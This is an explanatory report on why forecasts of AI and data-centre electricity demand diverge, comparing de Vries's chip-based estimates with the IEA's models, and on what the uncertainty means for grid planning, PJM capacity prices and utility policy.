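# Forecasts of AI electricity demand: why they diverge and what follows for policy

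## How do de Vries and the International Energy Agency estimate AI's electricity use?

Data centres are buildings full of servers, the computers that run websites, cloud storage, business software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of world demand. AI accounts for less than half of that total, but the companies that own the servers mostly do not disclose its share, and forecasts of AI's future use differ severalfold. Two of the main estimates of AI's electricity use come from the IEA and from Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who founded Digiconomist, a company that studies the unintended effects of digital technology.

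### Units and scope

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or supply, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1 GW. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, which is an average of about 55 GW (485 ÷ 8.76).

Data centres draw much less power on average than their capacity, the most they can take. The IEA estimates that the equipment installed in data centres in 2025 could draw up to 114 GW, which means it ran at an average of 48% of its maximum. Many buildings also have empty racks, so their design capacity is higher still. Announcements of new sites usually give capacity, so treating a "1 GW data centre" as using 8.76 TWh a year will overstate its consumption, by a factor of about two if the site runs like the average one.

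AI is also only part of what data centres do. The IEA uses the term "AI-focused data centres" for sites with many servers that carry accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. It expects these sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030. A set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), shows their consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030 while that of conventional sites grows by 40%. Those ratios imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 140 to 155 TWh in 2025, or about 30% of the data-centre total.

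The companies publish little that could be used to check this. De Vries-Gao (the name de Vries now publishes under) noted in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft and Google both named AI as the main reason for their rising electricity use in their 2024 environmental reports, but gave figures only for their data centres as a whole. Google's researchers had earlier put machine learning at 10 to 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021, but Google has since called such a split "not meaningful". Analysts therefore multiply the number of machines by the power ratings that manufacturers publish, which gives an estimate that does not depend on the operators' cooperation.

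### De Vries's figure for 2027

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, started from the sales of Nvidia, which then held an estimated 95% of the market for AI servers. Nvidia was on course to deliver 100,000 of them in 2023. Running flat out, they would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year, which de Vries called almost negligible beside the 205 TWh he took as the historical consumption of all data centres. But one analyst expected shipments to reach 1.5 million servers in 2027. Nvidia's older model, the DGX A100, draws up to 6.5 kilowatts (kW), and the newer DGX H100 up to 10.2 kW. The rest is multiplication:

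- 1.5 million × 6.5 kW = 9.75 GW, or 85.4 TWh over a year
- 1.5 million × 10.2 kW = 15.3 GW, or 134 TWh over a year

The calculation overstates consumption by assuming that every server runs at full power all year, but understates it by leaving out cooling and other overheads. De Vries noted both caveats but did not quantify them. With the values he adopted two years later (65% of maximum power, plus 20% for overheads), the range would fall to about 67 to 104 TWh.

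A larger limitation is that the range counts only the electricity used by one year's shipments from one manufacturer. It excludes servers delivered in 2025 and 2026, most of which will still be running in 2027, as well as other companies' chips. Press reports often presented 85 to 134 TWh as the total that AI would use in 2027.

De Vries concluded by "tempering both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic expectations". He thought shortages of chips and money would hold back growth in AI's electricity use in the near term. But he thought better efficiency was unlikely to cancel that growth in the long term, partly because of the rebound effect, in which cheaper use leads to more use.

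### Electricity per query

The same commentary contains a worst case for Google Search. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had estimated that building ChatGPT-style AI into every Google search would take 512,821 Nvidia A100 servers. At 6.5 kW each, they would use 80 gigawatt-hours a day, or 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. A second firm, New Street Research, estimated around 400,000 servers, which would use 22.8 TWh a year. At 9 billion searches a day, the two estimates come to 6.9 to 8.9 watt-hours (Wh) per search.

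De Vries considered this outcome unlikely, mainly because of the servers it would require. They would cost about $100 billion, and Nvidia could not have built them quickly. Written off over three years, they would reduce the search business's annual operating profit, which he put at about $42 billion, by some $33 billion. Existing services also used less electricity per request than that scenario assumed. SemiAnalysis's figures for ChatGPT in early 2023 implied at most 2.9 Wh. In January 2024, the IEA used the 2.9 Wh figure to calculate, as S&P Global reported, that AI in every search would require almost 10 TWh of extra electricity a year.

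Companies began to publish their own figures in 2025. Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Gemini, its AI model, and OpenAI reported 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query. Researchers at Microsoft independently estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for large models. In its April 2026 report, the IEA assumed a generous 1 Wh per query, to allow for some heavier requests, and multiplied it by 10 billion queries a day to get roughly 3.6 TWh a year. This calculation is the basis for the agency's headline finding that answering all conventional searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

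In two and a half years, estimates for nearly the same question fell from 29 TWh to 10 to less than 4. Much of the fall reflects a real drop in energy use per prompt, which Google reported fell thirty-three-fold in the twelve months to May 2025. Some of it is because de Vries's worst case assumed half a million servers running at full power day and night. The newer figures cover ordinary text prompts, but reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can use hundreds of times more energy per request. The IEA inferred from its own calculations that if text queries worldwide need so little electricity, most of the capacity that AI companies plan to build must be for something else. The companies have not said how that capacity will be divided among different uses.

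That is a good reason to prefer counting hardware to counting queries, because an estimate based on chips can be made without knowing how people use them.

### De Vries-Gao's count of chips

For his 2025 paper, also in *Joule*, de Vries-Gao based his count on chip packaging, which comes earlier in the supply chain than the finished servers he had counted before. Nearly all advanced accelerators of recent years depend on a packaging process called CoWoS, which joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dominates this process, and analysts broadly agree that it had capacity for about 126,500 silicon wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024.

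Nvidia took an estimated 44% of those wafers in 2023 and 48% in 2024, while its competitor AMD took 8% and 10%. De Vries-Gao calculated from each product's dimensions that a wafer could hold 28 or 29 accelerators from Nvidia's A100 and H100 generations, or 12 or 16 of AMD's larger devices. He assumed seven per wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which was only just entering production and had trouble with defects, although analysts at Morgan Stanley had assumed 14. These figures give a total of about 5.8 million accelerators over the two years.

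Each Nvidia and AMD chip has a published power rating, such as 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 750 for AMD's MI300X. Together, the chips are rated at 3.8 GW. But Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity. Most of the rest went into custom chips such as Google's, whose specifications are secret. If the rest use power in proportion to their share of the wafers, the total rises to 6.7 GW.

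Three adjustments convert the accelerators' rated power into likely consumption. The other components of a typical AI server add at least 79% to that rating. Utilisation, meaning average power as a share of the maximum, is set at 65%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, is set at 1.2.

| | Nvidia and AMD only | All accelerators packaged by TSMC |
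|---|---|---|
| Rated power of accelerators made in 2023 and 2024 | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| With the rest of the server (+79%) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Consumption over the whole of 2025 | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

De Vries-Gao compared the result, 46 to 82 TWh, with the IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for all data centres in 2024, and concluded that AI hardware might already account for 11 to 20% of a total of that size.

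The range is less certain than it looks. Its upper end depends on the guess about custom chips. Utilisation could plausibly be from 55 to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3, and combining the extremes widens the range to roughly 36 to 102 TWh. De Vries-Gao also acknowledged that analysts' estimates come from proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect, so he checked them against TSMC's statements to investors. TSMC confirmed that its capacity more than doubled in 2024.

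The paper also deliberately excludes hardware made during 2025. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again that year, so de Vries-Gao thought AI systems could be drawing 23 GW by the end of it. Because that is the draw at year's end, multiplying it by 8.76 would overstate consumption in 2025. If the draw climbed evenly from 9.4 to 23 GW, the average would be about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. The IEA's ratios for AI-focused sites imply a similar figure, 140 to 155 TWh. The agreement is partly luck, because AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers and older chips, but two fairly separate methods give the same order of magnitude.

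### The IEA's model

The IEA counts shipments too, but for every kind of data centre. Its method follows one that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States developed over two decades. Market research firms, chiefly IDC and Omdia, supply past and projected shipments of servers. The agency combines these with assumptions about how long servers last to work out how many are in service, then estimates what each draws:

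average power = (maximum power − idle power) × u + idle power

Here u is the share of a server's computing resources in use, whereas the utilisation rate in de Vries-Gao's calculation is a share of power. If a server draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at most, it draws 6 kW, or 60% of its maximum, when half its computing resources are in use. The IEA adds the electricity used by storage and network equipment, multiplies the total by a PUE that depends on climate and type of site, and sums the results for three types of site: companies' own server rooms, shared facilities, and the "hyperscale" sites of firms such as Amazon and Google. For 2025 this gives 352 TWh for computing equipment and an average PUE of 1.38, for a total of 485 TWh.

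The IEA's model improves on de Vries's approach by covering the whole installed stock. But the IEA takes its figures for server lifetimes, idle power and utilisation from estimates for the United States and applies them to the rest of the world. Its projections also depend on the accuracy of shipment forecasts. In the central projection, annual shipments of accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, in line with the industry's own forecasts.

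Because so much could change, the IEA publishes four cases. The table shows total data-centre electricity consumption in TWh. The figures come from the April 2026 report, except those in the last column, which come from *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's first report on the subject in April 2025.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 | 2035, as projected in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
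| Base | Current trends in AI use, investment and supply | 945 | 1,193 | about 1,200 (implied) |
| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI; supply constraints ease | 1,008 | 1,637 | over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, with more efficient models and hardware | 868 | 1,013 | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, disappointing revenue, local delays | 833 | 942 | about 700 |

The IEA's cases for 2030 fall within about 10 to 12% of the Base Case, largely because supply bottlenecks limit how fast anyone can build. By 2035 they range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. The IEA describes its 2035 numbers as exploratory and says that consumption could exceed even the high case. The low end of the range has moved most, with the 2035 figure in Headwinds, the agency's pessimistic case for the industry, rising by about a third in one year. In that case, consumption no longer levels off at 700 TWh.

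### How the IEA's projections have changed and fared

The IEA's first widely reported projection of the AI boom dates from January 2024 and looked only two years ahead. It gave a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a base case just over 800 TWh, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Those totals include cryptocurrencies, according to the passage reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). Some coverage omitted this, including Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*, which gave the 460 TWh as the consumption of data centres. Later in 2024 the IEA put data centres alone at 240 to 340 TWh in 2022, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*. Much of the difference between the January figures and the later ones comes from scope, though it could look like a sharp downward revision.

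Even after allowing for cryptocurrency, the IEA's January 2024 base case seems to have put ordinary computing too high and AI too low. Its chart for 2026, as The Verge described it, showed close to 600 TWh for traditional data centres, more than 100 for cryptocurrencies and less than 100 for AI. Without cryptocurrency, the total is a little under 700 TWh. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so their use would have to grow by some 40% in a single year to reach that total. AI-focused sites had apparently passed 100 TWh by 2025.

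The IEA's projections for 2030 have been much steadier. The Base Case of April 2025 was 945 TWh. The summary of the April 2026 report gives 950 TWh, but this is the same number rounded, as the report's data tables still give 945. In November 2026 the agency's annual World Energy Outlook raised the projection to roughly 1,000 TWh, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure, from the Stated Policies Scenario, is about 6% above the April Base Case and nearly matches April's Lift-Off Case, so the IEA's high case for 2030 in spring had more or less become its main scenario by autumn.

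The IEA estimates that data-centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, which it describes as in line with its projections. This is a weak test of those projections, because the estimate comes from the IEA's own model and the agency made it before any of the four largest operators had reported their electricity use for the year. A single year is also little evidence about 2030. Reaching the Base Case for 2030 would now take growth of about 14% a year, somewhat less than in 2025. Growth at AI-focused sites would have to slow much more, from 50% in 2025 to about 25% a year, which is enough to triple their consumption in five years.

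De Vries's forecast for 2027 now looks somewhat low, although many readers took it as a warning of runaway demand. AI-focused data centres probably used 140 to 155 TWh in 2025, more than the 134 TWh at the top of his 2027 range. This comparison overstates how far he underestimated AI, because the IEA's category covers chips of every make and age, along with cooling and the ordinary servers on the same sites, whereas de Vries counted a single year of Nvidia shipments. Annual additions are a fairer comparison. The IEA cites analysts who think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, and it says its Base Case roughly matches that pace. De Vries's figure was 9.75 to 15.3 GW from Nvidia alone.

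## Why do the forecasts differ so much, and are the high ones inflated?

In April 2025 BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, forecast that US data centres would have about 78 GW of capacity in 2035. It raised the figure to 106 GW in December 2025 and to 194 GW in July 2026. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes most of the latest increase to the project pipeline, which had grown by 101 GW since December. The pipeline consists of data centres that are announced, planned or under construction but not yet running.

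At an average utilisation of 69%, 194 GW in the US would use about 1,170 TWh a year (194 × 8.76 × 0.69), nearly as much as the 1,193 TWh in the IEA's 2035 Base Case for the whole world. Even at 50% utilisation, the US total would be 850 TWh.

Forecasts for nearer years also disagree. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. (The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, wrongly dates that range to 2030.) The lab's later *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 TWh in 2030, with outer bounds of 521 and 843 TWh. The 2030 forecast from 451 Research, a part of S&P Global, is higher, and rose from 117 to 183 GW in ten months, according to S&P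 Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

The table makes four US forecasts for 2030 comparable by assuming 50% utilisation, as Smith and colleagues do when they convert between capacity and consumption.

| Forecaster | Published | Capacity in 2030 (GW) | Consumption in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | 98 (converted) | about 430 |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 118 | 517 (converted) |
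| Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | 148 | 649 |
| 451 Research | April 2026 | 183 | 802 (converted) |

### Different starting points

The forecasts differ partly because estimates for 2025 already differ. BloombergNEF counted just over 47 GW of US data centres at the end of that year, while 451 Research counted 64.4 GW. Part of this difference is because 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mines.

The 64.4 GW must be closer to a measure of capacity or peak demand, although S&P Global describes it as power supplied by the grid. It can't be an average draw, because a constant 64.4 GW would come to 564 TWh over a year, more than the IEA's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025.

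The gap between 451 Research's and BloombergNEF's forecasts of US demand comes more from their starting points than from their growth rates. 451 Research expects demand to grow 2.8-fold by 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 2.5-fold. If 451 Research had started from BloombergNEF's 47 GW and kept its own growth rate, it would have forecast about 134 GW for 2030 instead of 183 GW, which would remove three-quarters of the gap.

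### Counting servers or counting sites

Berkeley Lab and the IEA count servers in much the same way, yet the lab's central figure for 2030 is about 50% above the IEA's. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments. Their data, from the market research firm IDC, show accelerator shipments rising from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.

Those shipment forecasts are unstable too. IDC has cut its 2030 shipment forecasts by as much as half but raised its revenue projections, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Analysts can also see orders only six months to two years ahead.

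BloombergNEF counts sites, which lets it look further ahead but risks including projects that fail. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data centre, and these 52 account for 87 GW. Across all 100, the median project is 8.7 times the size of anything its developer has delivered before. But BloombergNEF discounts the pipeline in its forecasts. When the pipeline grew by 101 GW, BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by about 40 GW.

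### Efficiency, reasoning models and the rebound effect

Forecasters also have to guess how much electricity future AI tasks will need, and efficiency is improving fast. The IEA's April 2026 report cites research showing that the amount of computing a language model needs to perform equally well has fallen by half about every eight months. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40% a year.

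New uses of AI, however, can take much more electricity per task. In tests that the IEA drew on, one mid-sized open model used about 0.05 Wh of chip electricity for a simple text response. The same model used 7.6 Wh with reasoning switched on, which made it work through a problem at length before answering. The IEA estimated that an agent making four to six calls to this model would use about 1.1 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it, about a thousand times as much as the simple response. The agent figures are extrapolations from benchmark tests, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

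A forecast that counts servers must make an equivalent assumption about how hard the machines will work. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Raising both numbers to 30% adds 133 TWh to the 2030 total, more than changing any other single assumption they tested. There is little evidence for either value. Some industry experts told them that idle power could reach 50% of rated power in commercial use, while a hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported 20%.

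Efficiency could also raise total consumption, through the rebound effect. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), a report that Nvidia funded, Koomey, Schmidt and Das argue against treating this as a law. They point out that energy is only one of the costs of computing, and that a new technology spreads because its benefits exceed its total costs. From 2010 to 2018, data centres' electricity use hardly grew even though demand for computing soared. But they concede that AI developers had so far put every efficiency gain into bigger and better models.

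Recent figures fit that concession. Google cut the energy used per prompt by a factor of 33 in a year, yet consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Efficiency alone has not been enough to hold consumption down, though these figures don't show that it caused the growth, as new products and heavy investment would have raised consumption anyway. The IEA doesn't expect this to change by 2035, when consumption in its High Efficiency Case is only 15% below the Base Case.

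### Investors' patience

Assumptions about money and adoption make a larger difference. In 2035 the IEA's Lift-Off Case is almost 700 TWh above its Headwinds Case, though part of that gap comes from local delays and supply constraints.

The IEA puts the cost of the data centres in its projections at $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which is more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. The leading companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026. The largest of them will use almost all the cash their operations generate, and AI companies already issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Stock market investors have become more cautious, and by February 2026 newer cloud companies had lost almost all the market value they had gained since the previous March. A forecast that extends today's construction boom to 2035 therefore assumes that lenders and shareholders will keep paying for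 it.

### Phantom data centres

The critics' best evidence comes from connection queues, the lists of requests to grid operators and utilities for new power connections. In December 2024, large users had requested 63 GW from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue reached 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The Texas grid's record demand is 85 GW, and BloombergNEF puts the data centres already running there at 8.9 GW, the trade publication Utility Dive reported.

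Much of that queue will never be built. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, examines why. Developers can build in many places and usually pay little to request power, so it makes sense for them to ask several utilities to supply the same project and choose later. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, can't check whether a project in one utility's forecast also appears in another's. Utilities also have little reason to question the requests, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

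In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, a guide for regulators published with the energy group GridLab, Koomey (2026) raises the same concern about duplicate requests. He urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

This criticism applies to the queues and to utility plans that rely on them. It applies much less to the forecasts by Berkeley Lab and the IEA, which are based on server counts rather than queues. Texas also has requests to connect 225 GW of wind and solar power, so large queues are not unique to data centres. Some planners have begun to correct for the problem. ERCOT, for example, now discounts utilities' projections based on past delays and the share of expected demand that has actually appeared.

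### Whether the world can make enough chips

London Economics International also tested the utilities' forecasts against the supply of chips. It added up data-centre forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector, taking the low case where there was a choice, and got 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that each AI chip, along with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1,500 to 1,750 watts. Manufacturers shipped 3.85 million such chips in 2023, and the consultancy assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. At that rate, six years of world production would support 63 GW of data centres. The United States would need 90% of those chips to reach the forecast growth, though it accounts for slightly less than half of world demand.

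The method is sensible, but the growth rate was far too low. London Economics International took it mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, and the supply of AI chips has grown much faster than that. TSMC more than doubled its capacity for packaging them in 2024. IDC data reported by Smith and colleagues imply that about 5.1 million graphics processors went to the United States that year, more than the 4.6 million the consultancy had estimated for the world. In the IEA's Base Case, manufacturers add around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. At that rate, the supply the consultancy estimated for six years would be used up in about three.

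Chip supply does limit growth for now. A shortage of the memory that AI chips need could last until at least late 2027, and the IEA cites it as one reason for not raising its 2030 projection. But the limit is well above the one London Economics International calculated, and it does not rule out the US forecasts.

### Utilities' record

Koomey and colleagues compared past forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of US electricity, and found that the forecasts were typically too high from 2009 to 2023. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues examined Georgia Power, the largest utility in a state where data centres are multiplying. They found that its forecasts of peak demand made between 2007 and 2016 were consistently too high. Forecasts made from 2017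 came much closer, but in 2023 the company again forecast a steep rise.

Utilities' record of overestimating demand is a good reason for regulators to question their forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the present boom, because national demand barely grew in the years the record covers, and anyone who expected normal growth would have overestimated it.

Manickaraj and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the utilities' current forecasts are. They ran 100,000 simulations for four south-eastern states, starting from 4.3 GW of data centres and drawing growth rates at random from 15 published forecasts. The utilities' combined forecast, about 13 GW in 2030, was higher than the vast majority of results.

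That outcome was more or less inevitable, because going from 4.3 to 13 GW in five years takes growth of 25% a year, and only one of the 15 rates was higher. Forecasters have since predicted faster growth. 451 Research's latest national figures imply about 23% a year, which would take the region to roughly 12 GW. The utilities' forecasts may still be too high, but by this measure the excess is now small.

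### Revenue, opposition and power supply

Other sceptics doubt that the industry can carry out its plans. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* gives three reasons: AI companies have yet to show they can make a profit, voters dislike data centres, and the country will struggle to build enough power plants.

The evidence on revenue is mixed. Inside Climate News cites a press report that OpenAI was on track to miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%, and argues that AI companies will need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue to cover their costs. But according to the IEA's April 2026 report, the major model providers reported that their active users had tripled and their revenue had grown fivefold in a year. This growth shows that demand for AI is real, but the investment may still not pay off, because even revenue that grows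 this fast may not catch up with capital spending of $715 billion a year.

Local opposition has had a limited effect so far. Opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of US projects in 2025, according to a count cited by S&P Global. But BloombergNEF knew of only 20 cancellations in 2026 by late July, while far more projects were going ahead. The effect could grow, as New York had just become the first state to adopt a moratorium on new data centres.

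Power supply is the most serious of the three objections, at least to the 194 GW forecast. To reach it, the United States must add 147 GW in ten years. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in one year. If that pace doesn't improve, the grid will provide about 100 GW over the decade and developers will have to build gas plants on site for the remaining 48 GW. They have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only 56% of that capacity has a target date. Using satellite images, the IEA found that work had begun at about a fifth of such projects in the United States.

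### Errors in both directions

Koomey warns of a long-standing tendency to overestimate the energy use of information technology. The best-known example is from 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of US electricity within a decade. In 2006, data centres used 1.5% of US electricity. Koomey estimates that even in 2024, all computing, including data centres, used about 6% of electricity worldwide.

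Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast, by contrast, was too low. Its researchers estimated that US data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014, and their main scenario had consumption staying flat until the projection ended in 2020. They hadn't foreseen the rise of AI servers. Consumption from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of their scenarios, and by 2023 it was two and a half times the 2014 estimate.

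Sceptics have underestimated growth as well. In February 2025, to put data centres in perspective, Koomey and colleagues used what they called an extremely high projection, in which data centres would use about 8% of US electricity in 2030. Sixteen months later, Berkeley Lab's central estimate for the same year was 11.8%, although the two percentages use different forecasts of total demand.

The latest short-term forecasts of capacity were also too low. In June 2025, 451 Research expected US data centres to need 58 GW by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 11% higher. BloombergNEF's count for 2025 was 16% above its own forecast. By contrast, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, at the low end of the range the lab had published that December, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped than it first thought. Capacity can grow faster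 than expected without electricity use doing the same, so the low capacity forecasts are not proof that consumption forecasts are too low.

The high forecasts for 2030 are mostly not inflated. Berkeley Lab based its 649 TWh forecast on expected equipment shipments, not developers' promises, and its 2028 estimate (464 TWh) is still near the middle of the range it gave in 2024. The 183 GW forecast from 451 Research is harder to defend because it depends heavily on a high starting count. Forecasts for 2035 rest on much less evidence. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on the lab's findings, Smith (2025) noted that forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, while longer ones are much more speculative. BloombergNEF's figure for 2035 grew two and a half times in fifteen months, and another change of that size, up or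 down, would not be surprising.

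## What does the uncertainty mean for power grids and climate policy?

Utilities must commit money to power plants and lines years before they know which forecast was right. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*. BloombergNEF's figures imply that data centres take only two to three years to construct, after a preconstruction phase of about three years for the biggest technology companies and nearly six for other developers. A utility that waits for data centre construction to start will be late, but one that acts earlier is relying on projects that may never be built.

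Planners have both overestimated and underestimated demand before. Around 1970, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, and the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecast. The agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers still pay for the abandoned reactors. Money spent on plants or lines for demand that does not arrive is called a stranded cost. California made the opposite mistake in August 2020, when demand in a heatwave exceeded its planning targets and nearly half a million people lost power.

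### How much to build

The right amount depends on which mistake costs more. As an illustration, suppose a utility expects new data centres to need between 2 and 10 GW, with every value in that range equally likely. Each unused GW of supply costs 1 unit, and each missing GW costs 3, because shortages bring blackouts and emergency purchases. The utility should build to the percentile of its forecast given by:

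shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + cost of unused supply) = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

Here the 75th percentile is 8 GW. With 8 GW built, there is a 25% chance that demand is higher, so one more small block of supply saves an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units per GW. There is a 75% chance that the block stands idle, so it also adds an average cost of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 units per GW. Because the saving and the added cost are equal at 8 GW, building more or less raises the average cost.

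| Supply built | Average unused (GW) | Average missing (GW) | Average cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GW | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 8 GW | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 10 GW | 4.00 | 0 | 4.0 |

The answer changes if a utility is held responsible for shortages but can charge customers for every idle plant, because overbuilding then costs it nothing. The formula gives 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, and the utility builds 10 GW. The total cost rises by a third, and customers pay it. Making the utility absorb a quarter of the stranded cost helps only a little, because the formula still gives 3 ÷ 3.25, or 92%, and the utility builds 9.4 GW.

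Independent power companies can instead build too little, because they lose their own money on an idle plant and a price cap limits what they earn in a shortage. If the cap cut their gain from supplying a missing GW to 1 unit, they would build only to the median, 6 GW.

When data-centre developers pay the stranded cost, the main benefit is a better forecast. Developers know more than the utility about their own plans, and paying gives them a reason to withdraw requests for capacity they doubt they will need. If this narrowed the forecast range to 4–6 GW, the utility would build 5.5 GW and the average cost would fall from 3 units to 0.75.

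### How forecasts reached bills in PJM

PJM's grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year, and it buys enough to cover the forecast peak plus a reserve. When the forecast rises, PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Because every successful plant receives the same price, a forecast of new data centres raises the cost of supplying everyone.

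PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt (MW) per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the three auctions since then, it has been between $325 and $334, and it would have been higher without a temporary cap.

PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported, and $6.2 billion of that was for data centres that did not yet exist. That is about $93 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Over the last four auctions, data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, as Howland reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These totals overstate what customers pay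 because the auction price does not apply to power that utilities generate themselves or buy under separate contracts, as Power Magazine points out.

SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of the data-centre and energy industries, puts more of the blame on PJM. Its report *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) attributes a rise of about 20% in the region's bills mainly to auction design and PJM's models of supply and demand. The two explanations are compatible, because badly designed rules can magnify the effect of a high forecast.

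High prices have not yet secured enough supply. PJM (2026) announced in July that its latest auction had fallen 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, even at the maximum price. But the requirement includes data centres that developers may never finish. If enough of them are not built, customers will have paid shortage prices when there was no shortage. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast.

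Removing them would lower prices but also weaken the incentive to build new plants. New Jersey's investigators found that uncertainty about data centres and the prospect of further changes to the market's rules already make such investment unattractive.

The effect on bills outside PJM may be much smaller. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares a baseline with a case in which US data centres grow faster. In the faster-growth case, average residential rates in 2035 are about 2% higher than in the baseline, while commercial rates are about 3% lower because data centres buy so much of the extra power. The model does not include developers' recent pledges to pay for their own supply.

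### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for commitments

In 2024, data centres asked AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory, for 30 GW, enough to more than triple its peak load, according to *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* (Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg). The utility stopped signing new agreements in central Ohio while it negotiated new terms. The state regulator approved the terms in July 2025, over the opposition of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

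New data centres of 25 MW or more must now pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. According to AEP, the utility's parent company, developers must also prove that they can afford these payments, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel. The law firm Vorys notes that developers lose their place in the queue if they miss a deadline for requesting a study, paying for it or signing an agreement.

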